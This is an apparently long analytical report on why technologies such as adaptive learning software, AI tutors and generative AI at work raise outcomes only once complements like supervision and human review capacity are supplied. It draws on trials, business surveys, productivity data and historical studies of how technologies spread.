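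| Time | No fixed hours | 90 minutes a day, six days a week, half of it on the software |

Extra time and adult help do not seem to explain the result by themselves. Berry and Mukherjee ran a trial of after-school tutoring in Delhi at about the same time, with pupils of similar ages. A respected charity taught groups of up to 20 for two hours a day, six days a week, without software. After a year, the pupils' scores in mathematics and language had not improved. But the tutors taught the normal syllabus for each grade, so the comparison does not show whether the computer mattered or only the easier material.

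de Barros and Ganimian (2023) examined individualised instruction more directly. Its benefits went mainly to pupils who started in the bottom quarter of their grade, whose mathematics scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations, according to J-PAL's *The Impacts of Computer-Based Individualized Instruction on Math Learning in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials. This supports the view that matching work to a pupil's level matters most for those who have fallen furthest behind.

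The Delhi results contradict a simple version of Toyama's claim. Weak pupils gained as much as strong ones, and the centres' instructors needed no teaching qualification. But the pupils and their parents had volunteered, and the instructors made sure the pupils used the software. Mindspark therefore made up for a lack of teaching skill, but the trial does not show that it could have worked without that effort.

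The gain in mathematics also did not show up in the pupils' school exams, which tested grade-level material, while the software mostly taught what pupils had missed in earlier years. Parents who judged the centres by school marks would have seen little benefit in mathematics, which may have reduced demand. All three centres closed soon after the trial because too few families would pay the subsidised fee of about $3 a month.

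### Adaptive software inside public schools

Public schools could offer the software without charging families, but they had to find time for it in the school day. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) tested this arrangement in a trial of 80 schools and about 6,500 pupils in the Indian state of Rajasthan. After 18 months, pupils in schools with the software scored 0.22 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in Hindi than the comparison group, which meant they had learned 50 to 66 percent more.

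In Rajasthan, the monthly gain in mathematics was about a seventh of the gain in Delhi. Differences in time spent on the software may explain much of this gap, because gains in Rajasthan rose in proportion to time spent. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that when the programme cut its support staff in schools during the third year, pupils at first used Mindspark less. Use recovered after managers noticed the decline and worked with the schools. By the 2024–25 school year, more than 2,200 government schools used the software.

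A trial of a different adaptive program in 120 schools in Andhra Pradesh produced a larger estimate. Pupils who used the program learned about 2.3 times as much as those who did not, according to EducationWorld. UChicago (2025) announced the result at an event co-organised by the software's maker, and the brief announcement does not give enough detail to judge the size of the effect. The effect is in the same direction as in the other Indian trials.

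Software also becomes cheaper as more schools use it. The Delhi centres cost about $15 per pupil a month, compared with about $22 in the public schools. For a programme in more than 1,000 schools, the developer budgeted about $2 per pupil a year for software maintenance and technical support. This excludes computers and the staff who supervise pupils.

### AI tutors

Chatbots can answer questions that the designers of a program like Mindspark never anticipated. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of one in Edo State, Nigeria. First-year pupils in public senior secondary schools practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The programme offered 12 sessions over six weeks, and teachers guided the pupils' work. Scores on the final test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, rose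 by 0.31 standard deviations. The gain in English alone was 0.23.

Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks* reports that pupils gained 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. This implies that a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the figure reflects slow progress in ordinary schools as well as the programme's success. The same conversion gives about 1.1 to 1.5 years for English alone. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of additional time and teachers' guidance. Pupils who attended more sessions gained more, according to ZME Science, but floods, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept some away.

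An experiment in a Turkish high school shows that a chatbot's design can matter more than access to one. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only their notes and textbooks. Another could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on teachers' notes about each problem.

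During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than pupils without one, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher. All of them then took an exam without help. Pupils who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the group that had never had one, while pupils who had practiced with the tutoring version did about as well as that group. Many pupils had apparently asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and done less of the thinking themselves. The tutoring version's hints prevented most of the harm but did not clearly improve what pupils could do alone.

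Companies have since released much better models than the one used in both trials. A newer chatbot would make fewer mistakes, which should help pupils who want an explanation. It would also give better answers to pupils who want to copy, so greater capability does not by itself remove the problem found in Turkey. The trials covered different subjects and lasted only weeks, so they do not show how pupils would learn with such tools over several years.

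### What software can replace

Work at each pupil's level seems to have been the most important complement in the Indian trials, and software can supply it. A teacher with 40 pupils across six grade levels can hardly prepare a separate lesson for each, but once developers have built a program that does this, serving another pupil costs little. A chatbot that gives hints is similar, because teachers can write its guidance once for many schools to use. Peru's laptops were powerful enough to run exercises at each pupil's level but came without them.

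Supervision is harder to copy. Instructors in Delhi and teachers in Nigeria had to be present at each session, and use fell in Rajasthan when the programme cut its support staff. Schools also had to set aside time, which software cannot do. Software might eventually motivate pupils well enough to need less supervision, but these trials did not compare the same software with and without an adult in the room. That comparison would also test Toyama's claim most directly, because it would show how much pupils learn when software provides both the teaching and the encouragement.

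## Generative AI at work since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, but most executives say it has not changed their firm's productivity. The benefit may only be delayed, as it was with electric motors. One reason for delay is already visible in software and research. AI can draft code and papers much faster than before, but people still have to check the drafts before relying on them.

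### What AI can do and how much firms use it

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In spring 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours. Models have also become cheaper to run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

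METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and machine learning. When a model succeeds only half the time, someone has to check which results are correct. A firm also has to connect the model to its records and procedures. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that economists can observe the price of computing much more easily than this cost of adjustment.

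The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 21.5 percent in early July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the bureau's results.

Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", while the new question covers any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of companies with at least 250 employees answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the new wording. Adoption seemed to be stalling under the old question, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to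 soar. That’s not happening* described demand as surprisingly flimsy. Adoption has risen steadily since then, which makes a lasting stall unlikely.

The wording changed again in October 2026, when a presidential order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of businesses that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and was 25.0 percent in the next survey. No one has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the 24.6 percent figure is the last one safe to compare with earlier ones.

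Large firms use AI more than small ones. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 percent of employment. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent applied it to three business functions or fewer. Firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, which was nearly right.

Individual use is wider but also shallow. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide. In the United States, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to a tracker cited in an *Economist* article carried by Mint. But work involving generative AI took up only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025.

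### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and universities asked the same questions of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. The table shows their answers, as reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

| | Firm uses AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | No effect on employment in past three years | Expected productivity gain over next three years |
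|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 89% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 95% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 81% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | over 90% | 1.4% |

In a later abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote only that "more than 80 percent" of firms reported no impact, which may be why press accounts differ. The adoption figures are far above the Census Bureau's, partly because this survey listed several technologies, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning, and did not limit the question to the past two weeks. Only 41 percent of the firms used language models to generate text.

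Australian firms were the least likely to use AI but the most likely to report an effect, so the number of adopters alone does not explain the results. How heavily firms use AI may matter more. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all. In Britain, which had an earlier round of the survey, executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

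Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average productivity gain so far of 0.29 percent by counting a small gain as 2.5 percent, a large one as 7.5 percent and "no impact" as zero. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". If the 89 percent of firms that reported no impact had all gained that much, the average would be about 0.45 percentage points higher. The survey is therefore good evidence against large effects by the end of 2025, but it cannot rule out small ones.

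A separate survey asked 734 American finance executives about their own companies. Their answers implied gains in revenue per worker in 2025 of about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, according to the summary in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas). The executives believed that productivity had risen considerably more. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains mainly to new products and better ways of reaching customers, and less to cutting costs. Such gains could take time to appear in sales, but managers could also be overestimating a tool they have paid for.

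### The dispute over American productivity in 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had predicted a delay of this kind in his research on computers and the J-curve, wrote in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade. He argued that the economy was moving from a phase of hidden investment to one in which firms collect the returns. According to new figures, employers had added far fewer jobs than statisticians first thought, so the country's output was coming from fewer workers than they had estimated.

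The *Economist* article in Mint gave a much less optimistic explanation for the same slow hiring. It estimated productivity growth at about 1.9 percent, close to the long-run average, because GDP growth had weakened at the end of the year. It also suggested other reasons for the gap between output and jobs. Tighter immigration policy had removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low, which raises average output per worker even if nobody becomes more productive. Spending on data centres had raised GDP, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found almost no underlying productivity gain after excluding the effect of this investment.

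Official data then moved towards Brynjolfsson's figure. In March 2026 Imas reported that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had come to agree with him that AI was visible in the national numbers. Furman calculated that nonfarm business productivity had grown 2.8 percent over the latest year and 2.5 percent a year over the latest two. This measure leaves out government and farming, so it is not directly comparable with the *Economist*'s estimate for the whole economy.

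Even if 2.8 percent is right, it does not show how much of the growth came from AI. The *Economist* article offers a rough way to estimate this. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025, and studies in real workplaces typically find that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 percent on the work it is used for. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points of extra growth. This estimate is generous because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

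Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth had begun to pick up before generative AI spread, so most of the improvement probably has other causes. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, than in less exposed industries, but the gap has stayed fairly consistent over time. If AI were already speeding up national productivity growth, the gap should have widened.

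Brynjolfsson was probably right that 2025 was a good year for productivity, but the claim that AI caused most of the improvement is poorly supported by this evidence. A contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point fits both the national figures and the executives' answers. Most of these data were collected when firms had hardly begun to use the more capable systems of 2026, so they provide little evidence about those systems.

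Some harms have already appeared. Data centres need so many memory chips that chip prices have risen for other buyers too, and Carollo and colleagues find that price increases linked to AI have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Young workers may also be losing opportunities. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But a Danish study of 25,000 workers by Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates ruled out changes of more than 2 percent.

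### More code but few extra releases

Programmers use AI heavily, and software companies record nearly all their work, so researchers can follow it from first draft to finished product. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared program. A colleague reads the change, and automated tests check whether it breaks anything. The team then merges it, combines it with other changes in a release and waits for users to install the new version.

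AI mostly speeds up the beginning of this process. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that pull requests among 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline level. A pull request is only a proposed change, so the count does not show how many were worth merging.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

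The weak-link formula can produce a similar gap. Suppose that writing code makes up 36 percent of the cost of a release, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and nothing else changes. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level, the number of releases rises to 1 ÷ (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3 times its old level. The 36 percent is chosen to match the result, so this does not test the model, but it shows that reports of a 180 percent increase in code and a 30 percent increase in releases can both be accurate.

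Several kinds of work can pile up between the code and its users:

- Reviewers have to understand a change they did not write, and a longer change takes longer to read.
- Tests find more failures. In three trials with nearly 5,000 developers, which Imas summarises, those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more pull requests, but the share of their builds (attempts to assemble a working program) that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.
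- Teams have to agree on what to build, and faster coding does not shorten the meetings in which they decide.
- Customers have limited time to learn new features and may not want more of them.

AI can also help with some of this by reading a colleague's code or writing more tests. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same mistake both times, just as correlated tests in drug discovery can miss the same problem.

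People also need enough skill to judge what AI produces. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. They scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The largest difference was on debugging, which is much of what a reviewer does. The sample was small, but a company whose junior engineers use AI instead of practicing could end up with fewer people able to check the work.

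Developers cannot always tell whether AI has helped them. In an early-2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to measure AI's effects by counting finished work rather than by surveying users.

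### What happens when submissions double

A hypothetical journal receives 100 papers a month, of which 30 deserve publication, and its reviewers can assess up to 110. If papers arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from submission to decision:

average time = 1 ÷ (review capacity − submissions)

With capacity for 110 submissions a month and 100 arriving, the delay is three days. At 105 submissions it is six days, and at 109 it is a month. Delays can therefore become long while submissions are still below capacity.

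AI then makes papers easier to write, and submissions double to 200 a month. Reviewers can still assess only 110, so the backlog grows by 90 papers a month. After a year it reaches 1,080 papers, and a new submission waits nearly ten months for review.

The journal may even publish fewer good papers than before, although researchers are writing more of them. Suppose only 15 of the 100 additional papers deserve publication. Good papers now make up 45 of every 200, or 22.5 percent. If the editors cannot tell in advance which papers are good, the 110 they review each month include about 25 good ones, down from 30.

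Doubling review capacity a year later would stop the backlog growing but would not clear it quickly. Reviewers could assess 220 papers a month, only 20 more than arrive, so clearing the 1,080 waiting papers would take another four and a half years. Editors could shorten the wait by quickly rejecting weak papers, if they can recognise them at a glance. They could also limit how many papers each author submits, which would make authors choose their best work. Without such a limit, an author who submits a weak paper gains a chance of publication, while most of the burden falls on reviewers, who have to assess it, and on other authors, who wait longer.

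### Papers, reviews and bug reports

Researchers who write with AI seem to produce more papers. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Authors who appeared to have adopted AI then posted between 24 and 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. The estimate relies on software that recognises AI-written text, and authors may have adopted AI when they were about to become more productive anyway.

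The same study found that AI had made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Before AI, papers in more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or presented at a conference. Among papers written with AI, the relationship reversed. Editors who once sorted submissions quickly by clear signs of effort now have to read further, so AI may reduce review capacity while increasing the number of papers.

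AI conferences faced this pressure early. The International Conference on Learning Representations received about 19,500 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 the year before. The field was also growing quickly for other reasons, so AI writing tools can explain only part of the increase. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 percent of the roughly 75,800 reviews were written entirely by AI. Such reviews help the conference get through its submissions, but a reviewer who submits one without reading the paper does not provide the independent judgement the conference wanted.

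Book publishing shows what can happen when new work needs no prior approval. New book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, according to a study by Reimers and Waldfogel that Imas describes. Much of the decline came from new authors. The thousand best releases in each category every month were better than before, but the top hundred were not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50 percent more value from the larger market. Readers can easily ignore a bad novel, so more books can help them even if most are poor. A scientist who builds on a false result may lose years, which is why journals cannot publish everything and let readers choose.

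The problem is worse in open-source software, because volunteers often do the checking. Daniel Stenberg's essay *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) describes a flood of AI-written reports of security flaws in curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data and whose development he leads. Only about 5 percent of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were genuine. Each report occupied three or four people, usually for at least half an hour. At those rates, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real flaw it found.

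Money was part of the cause, because curl paid rewards for genuine flaws and submitting a false report cost nothing. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026, which removed a reason to send bad reports but also a reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws.

The same technology has helped curl when a skilled person checked its output first. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find problems in the program, and his reports led to about 50 fixes. As models improve, more of the reports maintainers receive should be accurate. Maintainers would then waste less time on false reports, but somebody would still have to fix every genuine flaw, so the backlog could shift from checking reports to making repairs.

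Scientists also differ in how well they can use AI research in their own fields. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) examined papers outside computer science from universities with a record of AI research. Papers that cited AI research generally received more citations, and the proportional gain was largest at universities with an intermediate level of AI expertise. Tan and colleagues suggest that researchers there know enough to use AI methods but stay close to their own field's questions. This refines Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since more technical knowledge did not always bring a larger benefit. The study measured references to AI research, so it does not show whether the scientists used AI tools.

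### Machine-checked proof

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Many difficult proofs take much longer, and only a few people may be qualified to judge them.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a form that leaves nothing to interpretation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

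People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims and that the proof does not assume something equivalent to its conclusion. A proof about "all smooth solutions" is of little use if the formal definition accidentally excludes the difficult ones. But the theorem and its definitions may fill only a page or two, compared with fifty for the proof. If this cut the human work to two hours per manuscript, all 722 would take less than a year. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those still need traditional review.

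Machine checking directly increases the capacity for review, and AI can write more of the formal proofs as it improves. Mathematics is unusual because the technology that increases the number of submissions can also supply most of what is needed to check them. Checking is harder to automate in other fields, because Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that a laboratory recorded its measurements honestly or that patients took their medicine. Even in mathematics, Lean cannot determine which of 722 correct theorems deserve other mathematicians' attention.

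Software is somewhere in between. Engineers can prove that a program meets a precise specification, and they sometimes do for aircraft controls or encryption. But most programs have no such specification, partly because customers discover what they want only by using the product. Cancer screening shows that AI can help people check more work without formal proof, at least after a careful trial. In a Swedish trial of 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI did 44 percent fewer scan readings and detected more cancers.

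### Signs of faster absorption

Businesses are adopting generative AI faster than they adopted electric motors or computers. Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, American workers were using generative AI during 5.7 percent of their working hours. Computers took about three decades to reach a similar share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. The two measures are different, but the gap in time is large. AI started with an advantage because it runs over the internet on machines that most offices already have, so a firm can try it for a monthly fee without replacing a building or an engine.

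Customers' spending is stronger evidence than the number of users, since people may try a free tool and forget it. In late 2025, AI companies' revenue was about $50 billion a year, according to Mint. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic alone had revenue of more than $65 billion a year, according to a source that Reuters cited. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual rate near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies together bring in about $135 billion a year.

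That total is less than half a percent of American GDP, even before subtracting sales to other countries, and about a fifth of the $650 billion a year that JPMorgan Chase estimates the industry would need to justify its planned investment up to 2030. But it is growing far faster than spending on computers did in the early 1990s. The revenue shows that many customers expect enough benefit to keep paying. It does not prove that they benefit, because some companies buy AI for experiments that later fail.

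AI developers have gone furthest in reorganising their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If these figures are accurate, a large organisation has changed how it works in about 18 months, far faster than factories adapted to electric motors.

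The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and used its own models to rate how much of the work they led. A share of code measures activity, as the pull requests above do. AI companies are also unusually well placed to benefit because, unlike hospitals or schools, they have staff who know the models' weaknesses, already do most of their work on computers, and can change a procedure without waiting for an insurer or a regulator.

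OpenAI's results suggest that even AI developers still need people. In September 2026 the company announced that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet more than half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

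## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares all seven cases. People have used generative AI widely for only four years, while the history of Britain's factory towns covers more than a century. All the lengths of time are approximate because each depends on the start date chosen.

| Case | What became cheap | What stayed scarce | Who bore the cost | What closed the gap | How long it took |
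|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory towns | Yarn, iron, steam power | Capital, then sewers and clean water | Workers and their children | Reinvested profits (wages); single authorities, loans and a wider vote (sewers) | 30–40 years for wages; until after 1870 for life expectancy in towns |
| Electric motors and computers | Power, computation | Suitable buildings, procedures and trained staff | Mainly the firms that invested | New factories; reorganised offices and shops | About 35 years for motors, 20 or more for computers |
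| Drug discovery | Making and testing compounds | Tests that predict results in patients | Patients and insurers, through prices | Better disease models, in some areas only | 60 years of decline, then a partial recovery |
| Email | Sending messages | Recipients' attention | Recipients and email providers | Filters, later sender authentication | About 15 years for filters, 30 for authentication |
| Electronic health records | Storing and copying records | Shared records, doctors' time, a reason to cut costs | Doctors and taxpayers | Nothing yet, though AI scribes reduce some paperwork | Still open after 20 years |
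| Laptops in schools | Computers for pupils | Work at each pupil's level, supervision | Taxpayers | Nothing in Peru; supervised adaptive software in India | No gain in Peru in ten years; gains within months in India |
| Generative AI | Drafts of text and code | People able to check and use them | Reviewers, maintainers, possibly young workers | Formal proof in mathematics; otherwise still open | Four years so far |

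The gaps between better technology and better outcomes closed when somebody supplied what was scarce. Time alone was not enough, as Peru's ten years with laptops show. The cases differ most in how many people had to agree before anyone could supply it, from a single factory owner to a town's council, lenders and ratepayers.

### How the gaps arose

Electric motors and computers are the clearest examples of technologies that brought benefits only after people redesigned their work. Hospitals also needed to redesign their work around electronic health records, but they had less reason to try. Schools in Rajasthan had to fit adaptive software into the timetable before it could help. In such cases, disappointing early results are weak evidence against the technology, because the same technology may do much better in a new building or routine.

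Drug companies had a different problem, because faster screening could not make up for tests that poorly predicted how patients would respond. Peru's government bought computers for pupils who mainly lacked lessons at their own level. Programmers with AI now write far more code without releasing much more software. In these cases, buying more of the same technology or waiting does little until somebody works on the constraint itself.

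In the mill towns and in email, much of the burden fell on people who had no say in the matter, as it does on the volunteers who sort through AI-written bug reports. Benefits can also go to outsiders, as they did with drained courtyards, better disease models and cancelled duplicate scans, and people then invest too little in what the technology needs. Victorian towns had both problems, because mills drew in more people than the drains could serve and few landlords paid for better drains.

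Only email and generative AI gave people more to check than they could handle, and in both cases the checking took the recipient's time rather than the sender's. Drug discovery is similar, but a company pays for its own trials and so has a reason to hold back weak candidates.

The claim that misuse needs fewer complements than good use rests mostly on email, where spammers needed no retrained staff or new laws. Two other cases offer some support. Doctors could use record templates to justify higher bills without changing how they treated patients, while most of the promised savings required new ways of working. In the Turkish school, pupils could copy from an ordinary chatbot immediately, but the safer version needed teachers' notes on each problem. In British towns, sewage and disease came with the ordinary use of steam engines rather than from misuse.

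### Technologies that people absorbed quickly

All seven cases involve a disappointment or a harm, so they cannot show how often technologies disappoint. Selecting them this way also weakens conclusions about causes. Even if all seven required people to redesign their work, the need for redesign would barely help predict which technologies will disappoint if nine out of ten successful technologies required it too.

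Penicillin, by comparison, came into use quickly after researchers at Oxford showed in 1940 that it cured infected mice. American output rose about 300-fold between 1943 and 1945, the year pharmacies began selling it to the public. Production was the constraint, and companies overcame it by growing the mould in deep tanks. The US government coordinated the companies and bought the drug for the armed forces, so manufacturers did not have to wait for a market. Doctors already gave injections and could see within days whether a patient was recovering. However, Alexander Fleming had noticed the mould's effect in 1928, so penicillin's adoption looks quick only when measured from 1940. Heavy use also harmed people other than those being treated, because it helped resistant bacteria spread through hospitals within a few years.

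Covid-19 vaccines were faster still. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began mass vaccination that December. Decades of earlier research had given developers a method and a target. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined the data as they came in. Because the virus was so common, trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness. Drug companies rarely have such a quick and relevant test. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people had received one, largely because rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

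Mobile phones spread quickly in poor countries, where few homes had landlines. Callers needed no training, prepaid credit suited people without bank accounts, and a company that built a mast could charge everyone who used it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates that developing countries have reached 98 percent of the rich-country level for 3G networks and 135 percent for 4G, after allowing for income. These figures measure how many people live within reach of a signal. The same method gives only 43 percent for mobile phones themselves, so the networks spread faster than their use.

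Vaccines needed more complements than many slow technologies did, including freezers, clinics, trained staff and booking systems. The number of complements therefore seems to matter less than whether those who must supply them have the money, the authority and a reason to do so. Neither the three successes, which were picked with hindsight, nor the seven disappointments can prove this. But it also fits two other cases: email providers could install filters to please their own users, while Victorian drains mostly benefited the neighbours.

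### Adoption across countries and technologies

Studies of many technologies at once avoid picking cases by their results. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The sample is still biased because it includes only major technologies that eventually spread, so the 45-year average leaves out inventions that never caught on.

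Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use later grew. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then levels off, so if one country's fleet of steam and motor ships is still growing quickly after another's has levelled off, that country must have started later. They estimated the curve's shape from American data, applied it to every other country and chose the date that fitted best (the steps are in an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn 2008). For merchant ships this gives 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates describe the whole path of growth rather than the arrival of the first ship. They left out about a third of the estimates, which were implausible or too imprecise.

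The 2008 version also compares how much adoption lags depend on the technology and on the country. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent. Overlap between the two accounts for another 11 percent, and the rest is unexplained. If absorptive capacity were mainly a fixed trait of a society, the share for countries should be larger. A country that is slow with railways may be quick with mobile phones, which need less land, labour and public money.

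For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter. Part of this trend could be an artefact of the data ending in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years, because the average excludes countries that had not adopted it by 2003. This probably matters little for the internet, which nearly every country had by then, but it could matter for technologies that spread less evenly.

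Early adoption does not guarantee heavy use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the two separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag between invention and adoption fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to 6 years for the internet, and it fell fastest outside the West. But the gap between Western and non-Western countries in how intensively they used a technology was wider for newer technologies. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western ones, and one invented in 1980 only about 25 percent as intensively. Individual technologies vary widely around that trend.

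Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They do not try to explain why use diverged. Their measure of intensity reflects anything specific to one technology in one country, including taxes, missing roads and a lack of credit. The pattern still resembles what happened in hospitals and in Peru's schools, where the equipment arrived but people made limited use of it.

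The more recent estimates by Fink and colleagues cast some doubt on both trends. The gap in use between rich and developing countries narrows for technologies invented after 1990, but these are only 2G, 3G and 4G, all measured by network coverage, so it is too early to say that the divergence has ended. Newer technologies do not always spread faster either. The average lag is 2 years for 4G but 37 years for electric cars and 56 years for solar power, which Bell Labs first demonstrated in 1954. Much of the delay for solar power reflects the high price of solar cells, which lasted for decades, and is little evidence of anyone's ability to absorb the technology.

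### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Slow growth could also mean that research itself has become less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers multiplies, each researcher must be adding less. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that research effort across the American economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had fallen by a little under half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. It also fell in research on raising crop yields and on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in more than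 85 percent of the firms they examined.

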